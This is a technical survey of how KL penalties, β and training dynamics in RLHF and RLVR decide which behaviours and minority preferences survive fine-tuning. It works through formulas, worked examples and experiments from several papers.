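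As β shrinks, ideal training approaches the filtered model, which is the base model restricted to outputs that pass, with their relative probabilities unchanged. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never curse. Its ideal distribution gives zero probability to text with curses and scales up all other text by the same factor. One can sample from a filtered model without training by drawing outputs from the base model and discarding those that fail. Each behaviour's share of the remaining outputs is the share that ideal training at small β would give it, so these shares are a useful baseline for judging a real RLVR run.

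The filtered model is also the distribution closest to the base model among all those that always pass. If the base model's overall pass rate is A, then for any model p that always passes,

KL(p, p₀) = KL(p, filtered model) − log A

The divergence on the right reaches its minimum of zero when p is the filtered model. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) uses this to explain why a tiny penalty differs from no penalty. At β = 0, every distribution over passing outputs is optimal, including one that repeats a single correct answer. For any β above zero, there is exactly one optimum, which approaches the filtered model as β shrinks.

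Without the KL penalty, the course of training determines which of the equally optimal policies the model reaches. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a graph of 100 nodes, with a reward for any valid path. Without the penalty, the variety of its paths kept falling even after it reached 100% accuracy on the training set. Adding the penalty preserved variety but sometimes lowered accuracy. This is consistent with the formula, which gives failing outputs some probability at any β above zero.

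Dymetman also gives the exact relation between β and the pass rate at the optimum. To reach a pass rate of μ, set

β = 1 / ( log[μ/(1 − μ)] + log[(1 − A)/A] )

A target pass rate of 90% requires a β of about 0.23 if the base model passes 10% of the time, and 0.455 if it passes half the time. If it already passes 90% of the time, no training is necessary. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target pass rate, estimating the base model's pass rate, A, from a batch of its outputs, and calculating β from both. A single β still corresponds to different target pass rates on easy and hard prompts.

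These values are much larger than those in common use. In the 40%/80% example, where A is 44%, the optimal policy at β = 0.05 fails only about three times in a billion. If a real run at that setting still fails 5% of the time, it is far from the optimum, whatever its learning curve looks like, and its shares may not match the formula.

Two outputs that both pass keep their base ratio at every β. If the base model produces one correct proof nine times as often as another, so does the optimum, and weakening the penalty does nothing for the rarer proof. An entropy bonus does change the ratio. Some recipes add η times the model's entropy to the objective, and GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then proportional to

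p₀(y)^(β/(β + η)) · exp( r(y)/(β + η) )

With η = β, the exponent on the base probability is one half, so a 9:1 ratio between two passing outputs becomes 3:1. If two methods have the same number of wordings, and the wordings within each method are equally likely, the minority method rises from 10% to 25%. But the bonus raises the relative probability of every unlikely output, including garbled text that happens to pass the check.

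### Is the objective "designed to mode collapse"?

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a collapsed model is often the optimum of the objective that developers set, because small differences in reward become large differences in probability when the regularisation strength β is small, and because outputs that were rare in the base model stay rare when rewards are equal. If they are right, a better optimiser, more compute or more exploration would only bring the model closer to a collapsed optimum.

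The first reason is sound, as the 90/10 table shows, and it applies to most training with a reward model, because two behaviours will almost never have exactly the same effective reward. The second reason describes collapse only under the definition used by GX-Chen and colleagues, in which a distribution is multimodal if all high-reward outputs have a high probability. A filtered model that splits 99.9% to 0.1% between two correct methods is not multimodal by this definition, but the base model may have had the same split, in which case training removed nothing. If mode collapse instead means losing behaviours that the model used to produce, the pass/fail optimum loses a behaviour only if none of that behaviour's outputs pass, however uneven the base model was. Any behaviour with an above-average pass rate gains share.

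The conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes too broad a claim in its abstract, which lists "equal verifiable rewards" among the settings that tend to concentrate the target on one high-reward region. For pass/fail rewards, this is true when the base model's passing outputs were already concentrated there.

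One of their own experiments also shows more collapse than the optimum can explain. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to pick 1 or 2 at random and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one of the runs ended up producing a single number. Most of those runs settled on 1, which the base model preferred, and the rest on 2. At the values of β they used, the optimum is practically the filtered model, which keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the base model was much worse at formatting one number than the other, no β makes producing only 2s optimal, so some of the collapse must have come from the training process.

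The protection in the pass/fail case also depends on exact ties in reward. Suppose a developer adds a small length penalty, and the minority method's solutions are long enough to earn 0.01 less. At β = 0.001, the reward difference divided by β is 10, the same as for a difference of 0.1 at β = 0.01. A 10% minority falls to 5 in a million even though its answers are just as correct. GX-Chen and colleagues' title therefore fairly describes many real recipes that combine a pass/fail check with other reward terms.

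*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that KL regularisation "prevents mode collapse". It proves that the optimum gives every output a probability above zero if the base model does. The proof is correct, but by its standard, a behaviour with a share of 5 in a million survives, and a developer who draws a few thousand samples would probably never see it.

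The optimum under a KL penalty can have several peaks, because the reward can specify them. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) makes this point with a mixture of two bell curves. If the reward for each output is β·log(target probability/base probability), the tilted distribution is exactly the target. For instance, raising a behaviour from 10% to 50% at β = 0.1 takes a reward advantage of 0.1 × ln 9, or about 0.22. GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy, MARA, also adjusts the reward.

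### Reversing the penalty

A popular proposal is to penalise forward KL instead, since it grows without limit as a behaviour disappears. The objective becomes average reward − β·KL(p₀, p). GX-Chen and colleagues derive the optimum, which comes from a different family:

p(y) = β·p₀(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their base ratio. When rewards differ, the lower-scoring output loses probability much more gradually than under a reverse KL penalty. In the 90/10 example with a disadvantage of 0.1, the minority has a probability of 5.1% at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01 it has 0.9%, compared with 0.0005% under the reverse penalty.

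The same β doesn't give the same average reward under the two penalties, so this argument for the forward penalty is weaker than it looks. A fairer comparison sets each β so that the average rewards are equal. The following invented example has a best behaviour, one that is nearly as good, and a poor one that the base model produces most of the time.

| Behaviour | Reward | Base share | Reverse KL, β = 0.16 | Forward KL, β = 0.05 |
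|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.0 | 10% | 64.5% | 91.3% |
| Nearly as good | 0.9 | 10% | 34.5% | 4.7% |
| Poor | 0 | 80% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Both optima have an average reward of about 0.955, but the reverse penalty keeps seven times as much probability on the nearly-as-good behaviour. The forward penalty leaves more probability on poor outputs, so it has to concentrate the rest on the best behaviour to reach the same average. It would suit a developer who values something among the low-scoring outputs, but would be a bad choice for one who wants several good answers.

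With pass/fail rewards, the optimum under either penalty shifts probability from failing outputs to passing ones and preserves the base model's probability ratios within each group. The two optima are therefore identical at any given pass rate. The direction of the penalty can affect the path an RLVR run takes to the optimum, but not which passing behaviours the optimum contains.

The labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" obscure this because they apply to models too restricted to match their target, such as the single bell curve. A flexible model can reproduce the target's shares under either direction of KL divergence. If the target gives a minority behaviour 5 outputs in a million, so does a perfect "mass-covering" fit.

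The labels also make it easy to confuse two divergences. A forward KL penalty measures distance from the base model, whereas "mass-covering" describes minimising the forward KL from the target distribution. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, training with a forward KL penalty isn't equivalent to minimising a forward KL from any fixed target. They warn on their project page that the optimum under such a penalty "may not be mass covering".

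The direction of the KL divergence can still matter when a model falls short of its target, and several researchers think this explains diversity loss in practice. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss to the mode-seeking behaviour of reverse KL. Its method trains directly toward the filtered model, using a family of divergences that ranges from mode-seeking to mass-covering. Reverse KL won't work with this target, because a language model gives every failing output some probability, which makes the divergence infinite. On a benchmark of theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, the method beat all earlier ones on coverage. Dymetman, a co-author, argues that real networks may be unable to represent the filtered model, in which case the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" would again partly apply.

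Evidence on which direction of the KL penalty works better is mixed. Li and colleagues tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and database queries. They report that replacing the reverse penalty with a forward one, or with the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence, improved both pass@1 and pass@k over a standard RLVR method. But *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports that reverse KL worked better for mathematics on the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and suggests that forward KL kept entropy too high.

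Both results are consistent with the calculation. The pass/fail optimum would be the same at a given pass rate, so the differences must arise before training reaches it. Li and colleagues describe their penalty as a form of rehearsal, which is a plausible mechanism. Forward KL is an average over the base model's outputs, so training keeps returning to behaviours that the current model has almost stopped producing. A reverse KL penalty would miss these behaviours.

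## When people disagree: what happens to minority preferences

In RLHF, the rewards come from people's choices between answers, and people disagree. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one answer to a policy question and 40% prefer another. The answer that the minority prefers could still be the one the base model gives most often. That answer's share after training depends on the reward difference that a 60/40 vote produces, on β and on the base model.

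### Turning votes into rewards

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for scoring items from paired comparisons. It gives each answer a score r and assumes that people choose y₁ over y₂ with probability

exp(r(y₁)) / ( exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) ) = σ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. With enough votes on two answers, the fitted probability equals v, the fraction of votes for y₁, so

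r(y₁) − r(y₂) = log( v/(1 − v) )

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 51/49 vote gives a reward difference of 0.04, a 60/40 vote 0.41 and an 80/20 vote 1.39. This also gives β a natural scale, because one unit of reward corresponds to a 73/27 vote unless the developer rescales the rewards afterwards. DPO uses the same scale, since its loss is based on the same model with the reward written in terms of the policy.

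The fit does not depend on who cast which vote. A 60/40 result gives a reward difference of 0.41 whether it comes from two groups with firm and opposite views or from nearly indifferent people who each pick the first answer six times in ten.

### How a small β amplifies the majority

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, put this reward difference into the tilted distribution, the exact optimum of reward minus KL penalty. The factor exp(difference/β) becomes (v/(1 − v))^(1/β), so with two answers the optimum is

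p*(y) ∝ p₀(y) · v(y)^(1/β)

where v(y) is the fraction of people who prefer y. If the base model is neutral between the answers, β = 1 reproduces the vote. At β = 0.1, training raises the vote shares to the tenth power. Since (0.4/0.6)^10 is about 0.017, the answer that 40% of people prefer gets 1.7% of the outputs.

| People who prefer the minority answer | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
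|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 49% | 48% | 40% | 1.8% |
| 40% | 40% | 31% | 1.7% | effectively 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 5.9% | 0.0001% | effectively 0 |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1 in both RLHF and DPO, which corresponds to the two right-hand columns. Diversity is lost because the KL penalty has so little weight, rather than because of the penalty itself, which they blame. With no penalty, the optimum gives the majority answer every time, even when people split 51/49.

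They also expect training to remove harmless variety, such as the choice between two synonyms. This happens only if people prefer one synonym at least slightly. If people split exactly 50/50, the synonyms keep their base ratio at any β. If people split 55/45 and the base model uses both words equally often, the less popular word falls to 12% at β = 0.1 and practically disappears at β = 0.01.

For more than two answers, Slocum and colleagues replace v(y) with the fraction of people who like y best. In their invented survey on reducing income inequality, 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, and the other three options get 20%, 15% and 10%. After fine-tuning at β = 0.1, a neutral base model would recommend a higher minimum wage in more than 99.99% of its answers.

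This version assumes that one set of scores explains everyone's rankings, an assumption that can fail badly when groups disagree. Suppose 45% of people rank the answers A, C, B, another 45% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 10% put C first and split evenly on the rest. C beats both A and B by 55 to 45, so it gets the highest reward. At β = 0.1 it takes 79% of the outputs, although only 10% of people rank it first. Even at β = 1 it takes 38%. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes this as Borda-style aggregation, after a voting rule that scores each option by how often it wins comparisons. A pooled reward can therefore disadvantage both large groups by favouring a compromise that few people would have chosen themselves.

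### The base model's own imbalance

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point to a second cause, which remains at β = 1. The optimum multiplies the vote odds by the base model's odds. If the base model gives one answer 99% of the time and people prefer the rare one by 70 to 30, the rare answer's odds become

(1/99) · (70/30) = 0.0236

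which is a share of 2.3%. Here the majority of people lose, because their preferred answer was a minority behaviour in the base model.

Lowering β to 0.1 would raise the rare answer's probability to 98%, though only 70% of people prefer it. A β of about 0.156 would give 70%. But on another prompt with the same base split, where people prefer the *common* answer by 70 to 30, that β would give the rare answer 0.004% instead of 30%, so no single β matches people's preferences on both prompts.

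Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, where a trained model virtually ignores a minority preference, "preference collapse". They stress that it can happen even with a perfect reward model, so better preference data won't prevent it. Using a different divergence won't prevent it either, because the optimum still depends on the base model's probabilities.

Xiao and colleagues' evidence that real base models are this lopsided is weaker than it looks. They generated two responses to each prompt with Llama-2-7B and with the smaller OPT-1.3B, and compared the responses' probabilities under the reference model. One response often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is responsible, since longer responses generally have lower probabilities. If so, two responses expressing the same opinion could have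 a 99/1 imbalance just because one is longer. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how the model splits its answers between opinions.

### Changing the penalty to match the vote

Xiao and colleagues then asked which penalty would make the optimum match the reward model's preferences, with p(y) proportional to exp(r(y)). They add an unknown function R(p) to the reward and set the derivative of the objective to zero, which gives

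R(p) + p·R′(p) = −r + constant

In a matching policy, r equals log p plus a constant. Substituting this and solving the differential equation gives

R(p) = −log p + constant

The general solution has another term, C/p, but its average doesn't depend on the policy. The average of −log p is the entropy, so preference-matching RLHF maximises average reward plus entropy. This is the same as ordinary RLHF at β = 1 with a reference model that gives every possible string the same probability.

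Almost every possible string is gibberish. Perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, was about 2,340 for OPT-1.3B trained this way, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. One sample from Llama-2-7B repeated the word "thank" over and over.

Xiao and colleagues therefore used a conditional version, which subtracts the following from the reward:

- log p(y), if p₀(y) is at least a threshold c
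- log( p(y)/p₀(y) ), if p₀(y) is below c

The optimum then matches the reward model only among outputs whose probability under the base model is above a threshold. The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Hardly any complete answers have a probability that high, so the thresholds presumably apply to individual tokens.

For the test, they split a public dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers into 20% for SFT, 40% for the reward model and 40% for RL. They then generated pairs of answers to test prompts and measured the KL divergence from the trained model's relative probabilities to the reward model's preferences. These are their headline comparisons:

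| Model | Training | Divergence from reward model | Entropy | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Standard RLHF | 2.23 | 1.05 | 108 |
| Llama-2-7B, β = 1 | Conditional matching, c = 0.3 | 1.57 | 0.79 | 254 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Standard RLHF | 1.16 | 1.85 | 110 |
| OPT-1.3B, β = 0.1 | Conditional matching, c = 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.71 | 229 |

The divergence fell by 29% in Llama and 41% in OPT. But entropy also fell, so the method didn't make outputs more varied by this measure, and their length more than doubled. The average lengths are close to 256, which suggests that many answers hit a length limit. Answers of equal length tend to have more similar probabilities, which could account for some of the drop in divergence. The OPT result also has a different target from the Llama one. Xiao and colleagues divide the reward by β before computing the preferences to match,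 so at β = 0.1 a 60/40 preference becomes a target of about 98/2. They defend this as a way to calibrate an imperfect reward model, but the resulting target is far from the preferences the raters expressed.

Slocum and colleagues keep the base model in the objective and give it a separate weight. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy between the trained and base models minus the trained model's entropy. Their method, soft preference learning, weights these parts separately:

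average reward + α · entropy(p) − β · cross-entropy(p, p₀)

Setting α = β gives ordinary RLHF, and a larger α amounts to the entropy bonus discussed earlier, with η = α − β. With two answers, the optimum becomes

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(β/α) · v(y)^(1/α)

At α = 1, the vote is not amplified. If β is 0.1, the base model has less influence, because its probabilities are raised to the power 0.1. In the example with a 99/1 base split and a 70/30 vote for the rare answer, that answer would get 60% with these settings. Under an ordinary KL penalty, it would get 2.3% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1.

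Slocum and colleagues also put the two weights into the DPO loss, where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one:

−log σ( α · log(p(y⁺)/p(y⁻)) − β · log(p₀(y⁺)/p₀(y⁻)) )

The ratio α/β works like a sampling temperature for whole answers. Ordinary temperature flattens each token's distribution separately, so a long answer has many chances to go wrong. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity against three of quality, and soft preference learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine plots. It did better on six of the nine when compared with sampling methods that also cut off unlikely tokens.

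In a second experiment, they trained another Mistral model with β = 0.1 and gave it up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. On the hard problems in GSM8K, a grade-school benchmark, soft preference learning with α/β = 1.1 solved 58.3%, compared with 48.8% for DPO and 54.1% for DPO at a slightly higher temperature. On the easy problems, its success rate with a single attempt was 24.3%, compared with 34.2% for DPO, so someone who samples once per question would lose accuracy without benefiting from the added diversity. When both methods also used a cutoff for unlikely tokens, the results on hard problems were mixed.

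These experiments don't show that a model can match a population's split. The largest ratio Slocum and colleagues tried, 11, is slightly more than the vote-matching formula requires at β = 0.1. But quality suffers at high ratios, so they recommend a middle setting. Under the formula, a 40% minority gets only 12% of the outputs at a ratio of 2, and only 2.4% at 1.1. They also had models respond 32 times to each of 60 political statements. Responses at a ratio of 2 were coherent and covered a wider spread of opinions than DPO's, but the researchers didn't compare that spread with the opinions of any real population.

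### One reward for several groups

A vote share is an average over people, and the groups behind it may care about different things. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on how badly a single reward fits each group. If a group supplies a fraction g of the feedback, the distance between the parameters of the pooled reward and those of the group's own reward is at least

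ε(1 − g) / (4D)

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D limits the size of the reward model's features. Smaller and more distinctive groups therefore have a larger guaranteed mismatch. Chakraborty and colleagues call the resulting bound on the policy an impossibility result, though what it rules out is fairly modest: one reward can't be exactly right for people who want different things.

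In their experiments, the mismatch quickly became serious. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes, trained one reward model on the pooled choices, and varied how many raters came from each group.

| Majority : minority raters | Accuracy on majority's choices | Accuracy on minority's choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
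| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

At a majority-to-minority ratio of 2:1, the reward model already predicts the minority's choices slightly worse than chance. At 10:1 it is wrong about them more often than right, so maximising this reward would tend to push the language model away from what the minority wants.

A minority preference can be lost even when it is compatible with the majority's. In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated feedback favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Short, positive reviews would have satisfied both groups, but standard RLHF produced long, positive ones.

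MaxMin-RLHF, their remedy, first sorts the raters into groups. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best predicts that person's choices, refits the reward models, and repeats. It then trains the language model for whichever group is currently worst off:

maximise over p: ( lowest average reward of any group ) − β · KL(p, p₀)

The GPT-2 model trained this way wrote reviews that were both positive and short. On Tulu2-7B, a larger model, the minority's win rate against the untrained model was 60% with MaxMin and 45% with a single reward fitted to 10:1 data. For the majority, the win rates were 57.5% and 55.1%. GPT-4 judged these comparisons on only 50 prompts, so the minority's 15-point gain is more convincing than the majority's 2.4-point gain.

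MaxMin requires data on which choices came from the same rater, which many datasets don't record. It also compares rewards across groups, but the Bradley–Terry model fixes each group's scores only up to an added constant, so which group counts as worst-off can depend on how the developer sets each group's zero point. A very small group can also end up steering the whole model. More fundamentally, serving a minority of people doesn't guarantee that a minority behaviour survives. If one kind of review satisfies both groups, a model trained with MaxMin can produce only that kind.

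### Does RLHF serve people well on average?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) judge a training method by the average utility it gives users, where each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case over populations. A distortion of 3 means that, in the worst case, another policy equally close to the base model could have given users three times the average utility.

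The results depend on how decisively people choose. Let λ be the number that multiplies a difference in utility to give a difference in Bradley–Terry score. (The papers on distortion call it β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty.) When λ is large, people nearly always choose the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly, so their votes no longer show how strongly they prefer it.

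For example, suppose 60% of people get a utility of 0.1 from answer A and nothing from B, while 40% get 0.9 from B and nothing from A. Average utility is 0.06 for A and 0.36 for B. At λ = 5, the majority's preference is weak enough that they often vote for B by chance, and B wins 62% of the votes. At λ = 20, A wins 53%, and a reward model fitted to these votes scores A higher, even though its average utility is one sixth of B's.

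Some of this loss is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about λ/2 on some population. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a policy that does as well as possible in head-to-head votes against any rival policy. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with λ once training has to stay close to a reference model, and can be unlimited if the two answers in a comparison aren't sampled independently. (*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* tries to recover the missing information from how long people take to choose.)

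In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the reference model produces. They analyse RLHF with clipped rewards and find that, in what they call a representative regime, distortion grows roughly in proportion to λ·B, where B is a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions of answers. If the compared answers come from the reference model itself, distortion is proportional to λ, the best possible growth rate. The loss is "relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme", according to the paper's ICML 2026 summary.

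This result is more useful to a developer who collects fresh comparisons on the reference model's own outputs than to one who reuses a public dataset of answers written by other models. Even without a mismatch between the dataset and the reference model, the guarantee is a multiple of λ, so "decent" means close to the unavoidable worst case, which can itself be bad. An average also doesn't show who bears the loss. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) examines this for each participant.

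None of this protects minority answers, because a method can have low distortion and still cause complete collapse. If 60% of people want A, 40% want B and all of them care equally, always answering A satisfies 60% of users. Answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time satisfies only 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). With no constraint from the reference model, Nash learning would also produce A every time.

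### Should a model reproduce the split?

That arithmetic is the main argument against matching the population, at least when each user sees one answer and the model knows nothing about them. The case for matching is stronger when users see several answers. With two independent samples, the 60/40 policy shows 76% of users at least one answer they prefer, compared with 60% for the collapsed policy. Showing both A and B instead of sampling at random would satisfy everyone.

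Slocum and colleagues worry more about society than about individual satisfaction. If millions of people consult a model that gives the majority opinion 99% of the time, the model may reinforce dominant views. Picking an opinion at random for each user doesn't show any of them that others disagree, whereas a single answer that sets out the main positions does. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish, where it matters whether customers split 90/10 or 20/80. A model that reports the split would help the chain more than one that recommends the vegan dish in nine conversations out of ten. Sampling in proportion to people's preferences makes most sense when the user wants the samples themselves, as with simulated survey responses or a batch of story ideas.

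Xiao and colleagues want the model to match the split in raters' preferences only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or preference. On factual questions, raters often disagree because some of them have made a mistake. If everyone would prefer the correct answer on reflection but one rater in five misreads it, a model that matches the 80/20 vote is wrong a fifth of the time. A small β helps here because it works like a majority vote and filters out the mistakes.

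Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed 37% of the time in the dataset used for their chat experiments, and that much of this is probably noise. Raters would disagree about this often if every question split them 75/25. Developers can estimate the noise by showing some raters the same pair twice, with enough time between for them to forget their first choice. If raters contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict one another, there is little real disagreement to preserve. If they rarely contradict themselves, the minority preference is real, and training with a β of 0.1 will nearly eliminate it from the model's outputs.

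## Why training loses behaviours that the calculation says should survive

Training often ends with fewer behaviours than the optimum contains. When GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a model equally for picking 1 or 2, nearly every run settled on a single number. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and more than one can apply to the same run. Each produces different signs, which can help a developer decide what to change.

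Most of this work concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If two behaviours pass the check equally often, the filtered model keeps them in the same ratio as the base model, so any drift in that ratio comes from the training process.

### All correct distributions earn the same reward

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) starts from the fact that, without a KL penalty, every distribution over correct answers is optimal. Once a model is always correct, the reward can't bring back a method the model has lost.

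A small KL penalty breaks the tie only weakly. Suppose the filtered model gives two correct methods 83.3% and 16.7%. Deleting the rarer method lowers the objective by 0.182·β, which is about 0.0002 at β = 0.001. The average reward of 1,024 answers with a 99% pass rate has a standard error of 0.003, so this drop would be too small to notice on a reward curve.

Because of this indifference, something other than the reward determines each behaviour's share. The indifference doesn't remove a behaviour by itself, since a model that already matched the filtered model would stay there under exact gradients.

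If two runs from the same base model reach the same reward with different random seeds but end with different shares of each behaviour, that is the clearest sign that the reward did not determine those shares. Within a single run, the equivalent sign is that the shares keep changing while the reward curve is flat.

### Frequent answers get larger updates

The simplest model of training is a table with one adjustable number, or logit, for each possible answer. Write zᵢ for the logit of answer i. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

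pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Raising zᵢ slightly raises pᵢ at a rate of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and lowers every other pₖ at a rate of pₖpᵢ. If answer i earns rᵢ and the average reward is R = Σₖ pₖrₖ, then the effect of zᵢ on the average is

∂R/∂zᵢ = pᵢrᵢ − pᵢ·Σₖ pₖrₖ = pᵢ·(rᵢ − R)

Policy-gradient training moves each logit in proportion to this quantity. The term in brackets is the advantage, meaning how much better the answer is than average. The factor pᵢ appears because the model samples a common answer more often, and so reinforces it more often. Subtracting the rule for one answer from the rule for another gives

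rate of change of log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ·(rᵢ − R) − pⱼ·(rⱼ − R)

With pass/fail rewards, R is the accuracy. For two correct answers, A and B, the rate is therefore

(p_A − p_B) · (1 − accuracy)

This is positive whenever A is more common than B, so the gap between them widens even though both earn the same reward. Lochab and colleagues derive the same drift for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used RLVR algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation.

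The following example is calculated from this rule, not taken from any of the papers. The model starts with correct answer A at 50%, correct answer B at 10% and a wrong answer at 40%. Training uses exact gradients, very small steps and no penalty. The sum of the three logits and the difference exp(−z_A) − exp(−z_B) stay constant throughout, and together they determine the whole path.

| Accuracy | A | B | B if the ratio stayed 5:1 |
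|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (start) | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | 82.3% | 7.7% | 15% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 2.9% | 16.5% |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 1.0% | 16.7% |

The filtered model would give B a 16.7% share, but in training B rises only to 10.1% early on and then declines. Someone who watched only B's share would see almost nothing wrong at first. B then loses two thirds of its remaining share as accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9%. GRPO's division by the standard deviation wouldn't help, because in large groups it changes how fast training follows this path but not the path itself.

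In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) prove the same rule and conclude that collapse is inevitable. But they write in the abstract that the logarithm of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities evolves linearly in their reward difference. If it did, two equally good answers would always keep the same ratio, and the example would reach 99% accuracy with A at 82.5% and B at 16.5%.

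The abstract's description fits the natural policy gradient. Ordinary gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how far the logits move, whereas the natural gradient uses the Fisher information matrix to measure how much the output distribution changes. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) shows that for a softmax table this is the same matrix that converts changes in logits into changes in probabilities. Multiplying the gradient by the matrix's inverse therefore cancels the factor pᵢ, and each logit moves by rᵢ − R alone. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) gives both update rules.

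According to *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025), each natural gradient step multiplies an option's probability by exp(step size × value) and renormalises. If the model is a table of probabilities for complete answers, the value is the reward. After steps whose sizes add up to T, the model is the base model times exp(T·r), normalised, which is the tilted distribution at β = 1/T. A developer who could train this way would get the calculated shares without any penalty by stopping when T = 1/β.

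Real training doesn't follow either rule exactly, because developers usually use an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, and because a network has no separate logit for each answer. The 2.9% in the example therefore shows the direction of the drift but doesn't predict its size.

Sinha and colleagues also overstate the speed of collapse. They argue that the ratio grows exponentially, which requires the advantage to stay roughly constant. With pass/fail rewards, a correct answer's advantage is 1 − accuracy, which shrinks as accuracy rises. In the example, B's share still approaches zero, but it eventually falls only with the square root of the failure rate, so reducing errors a hundredfold cuts B's share about tenfold.

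#### What a KL penalty does to the drift

Sinha and colleagues say that their rule holds with KL regularisation too, "as long as the objective remains expected return". But adding a penalty changes the objective. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* gives the gradient with a KL term, which in the notation used here is

pᵢ · ( rᵢ − β·log(pᵢ/p₀ᵢ) − average of the same quantity over the model's answers )

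The gradient is zero at the tilted distribution, so collapse is no longer inevitable. But the factor pᵢ multiplies the penalty as well as the reward, so once a behaviour has become rare, the penalty pulls it only weakly back toward its base share.

In the same example with β = 0.05, the log-ratio of A to B initially grows at a rate of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If B falls to 0.1%, with A at 99.9%, the penalty shrinks the log-ratio at a rate of about 0.0005, which is 300 times slower. The optimum still contains plenty of B, but the model might never return to it in a training run of ordinary length.

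#### Which unit grows?

A behaviour usually covers many outputs, and in a table with one logit per output, the size of each output's update depends on that output's own probability. Suppose behaviour A has 50% of the probability, spread evenly over 500 wordings, and behaviour B has 10%, all on one wording. Each wording of A has a probability of 0.1%, so B gets updates 100 times as large and would overtake A.

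In a network, reinforcing one wording usually makes similar wordings more likely too, so a behaviour's total share matters more. Sinha and colleagues show something like this with a policy that moves across a grid, choosing a direction at each square. Two destinations earn the same reward, but 35 paths lead to one and only 7 to the other. A table with one logit per path would keep equally likely paths equally likely, and so preserve the 35:7 ratio. GRPO with an entropy bonus found both destinations early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of its samples went to the one with more paths. Many of those paths share squares, so rewarding one changes the probability of the others.

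Lochab and colleagues handle this by treating all solutions that use the same strategy as one answer. This simplification is reasonable when the network generalises well within a strategy but poorly between strategies. It would be misleading for a minority method with one standard wording, which might do better than its share suggests.

A developer can look for this mechanism in a real run by plotting log(w_A/w_B) among passing answers for two behaviours with similar pass rates. Steady growth in favour of the behaviour that started ahead, in every repeat of the run, suggests frequency-weighted updates. The growth should be fastest while many answers still fail and slow down as accuracy approaches 100%. If the rarer behaviour has a lower pass rate, the optimum accounts for part of the change, and that part isn't evidence of a problem.

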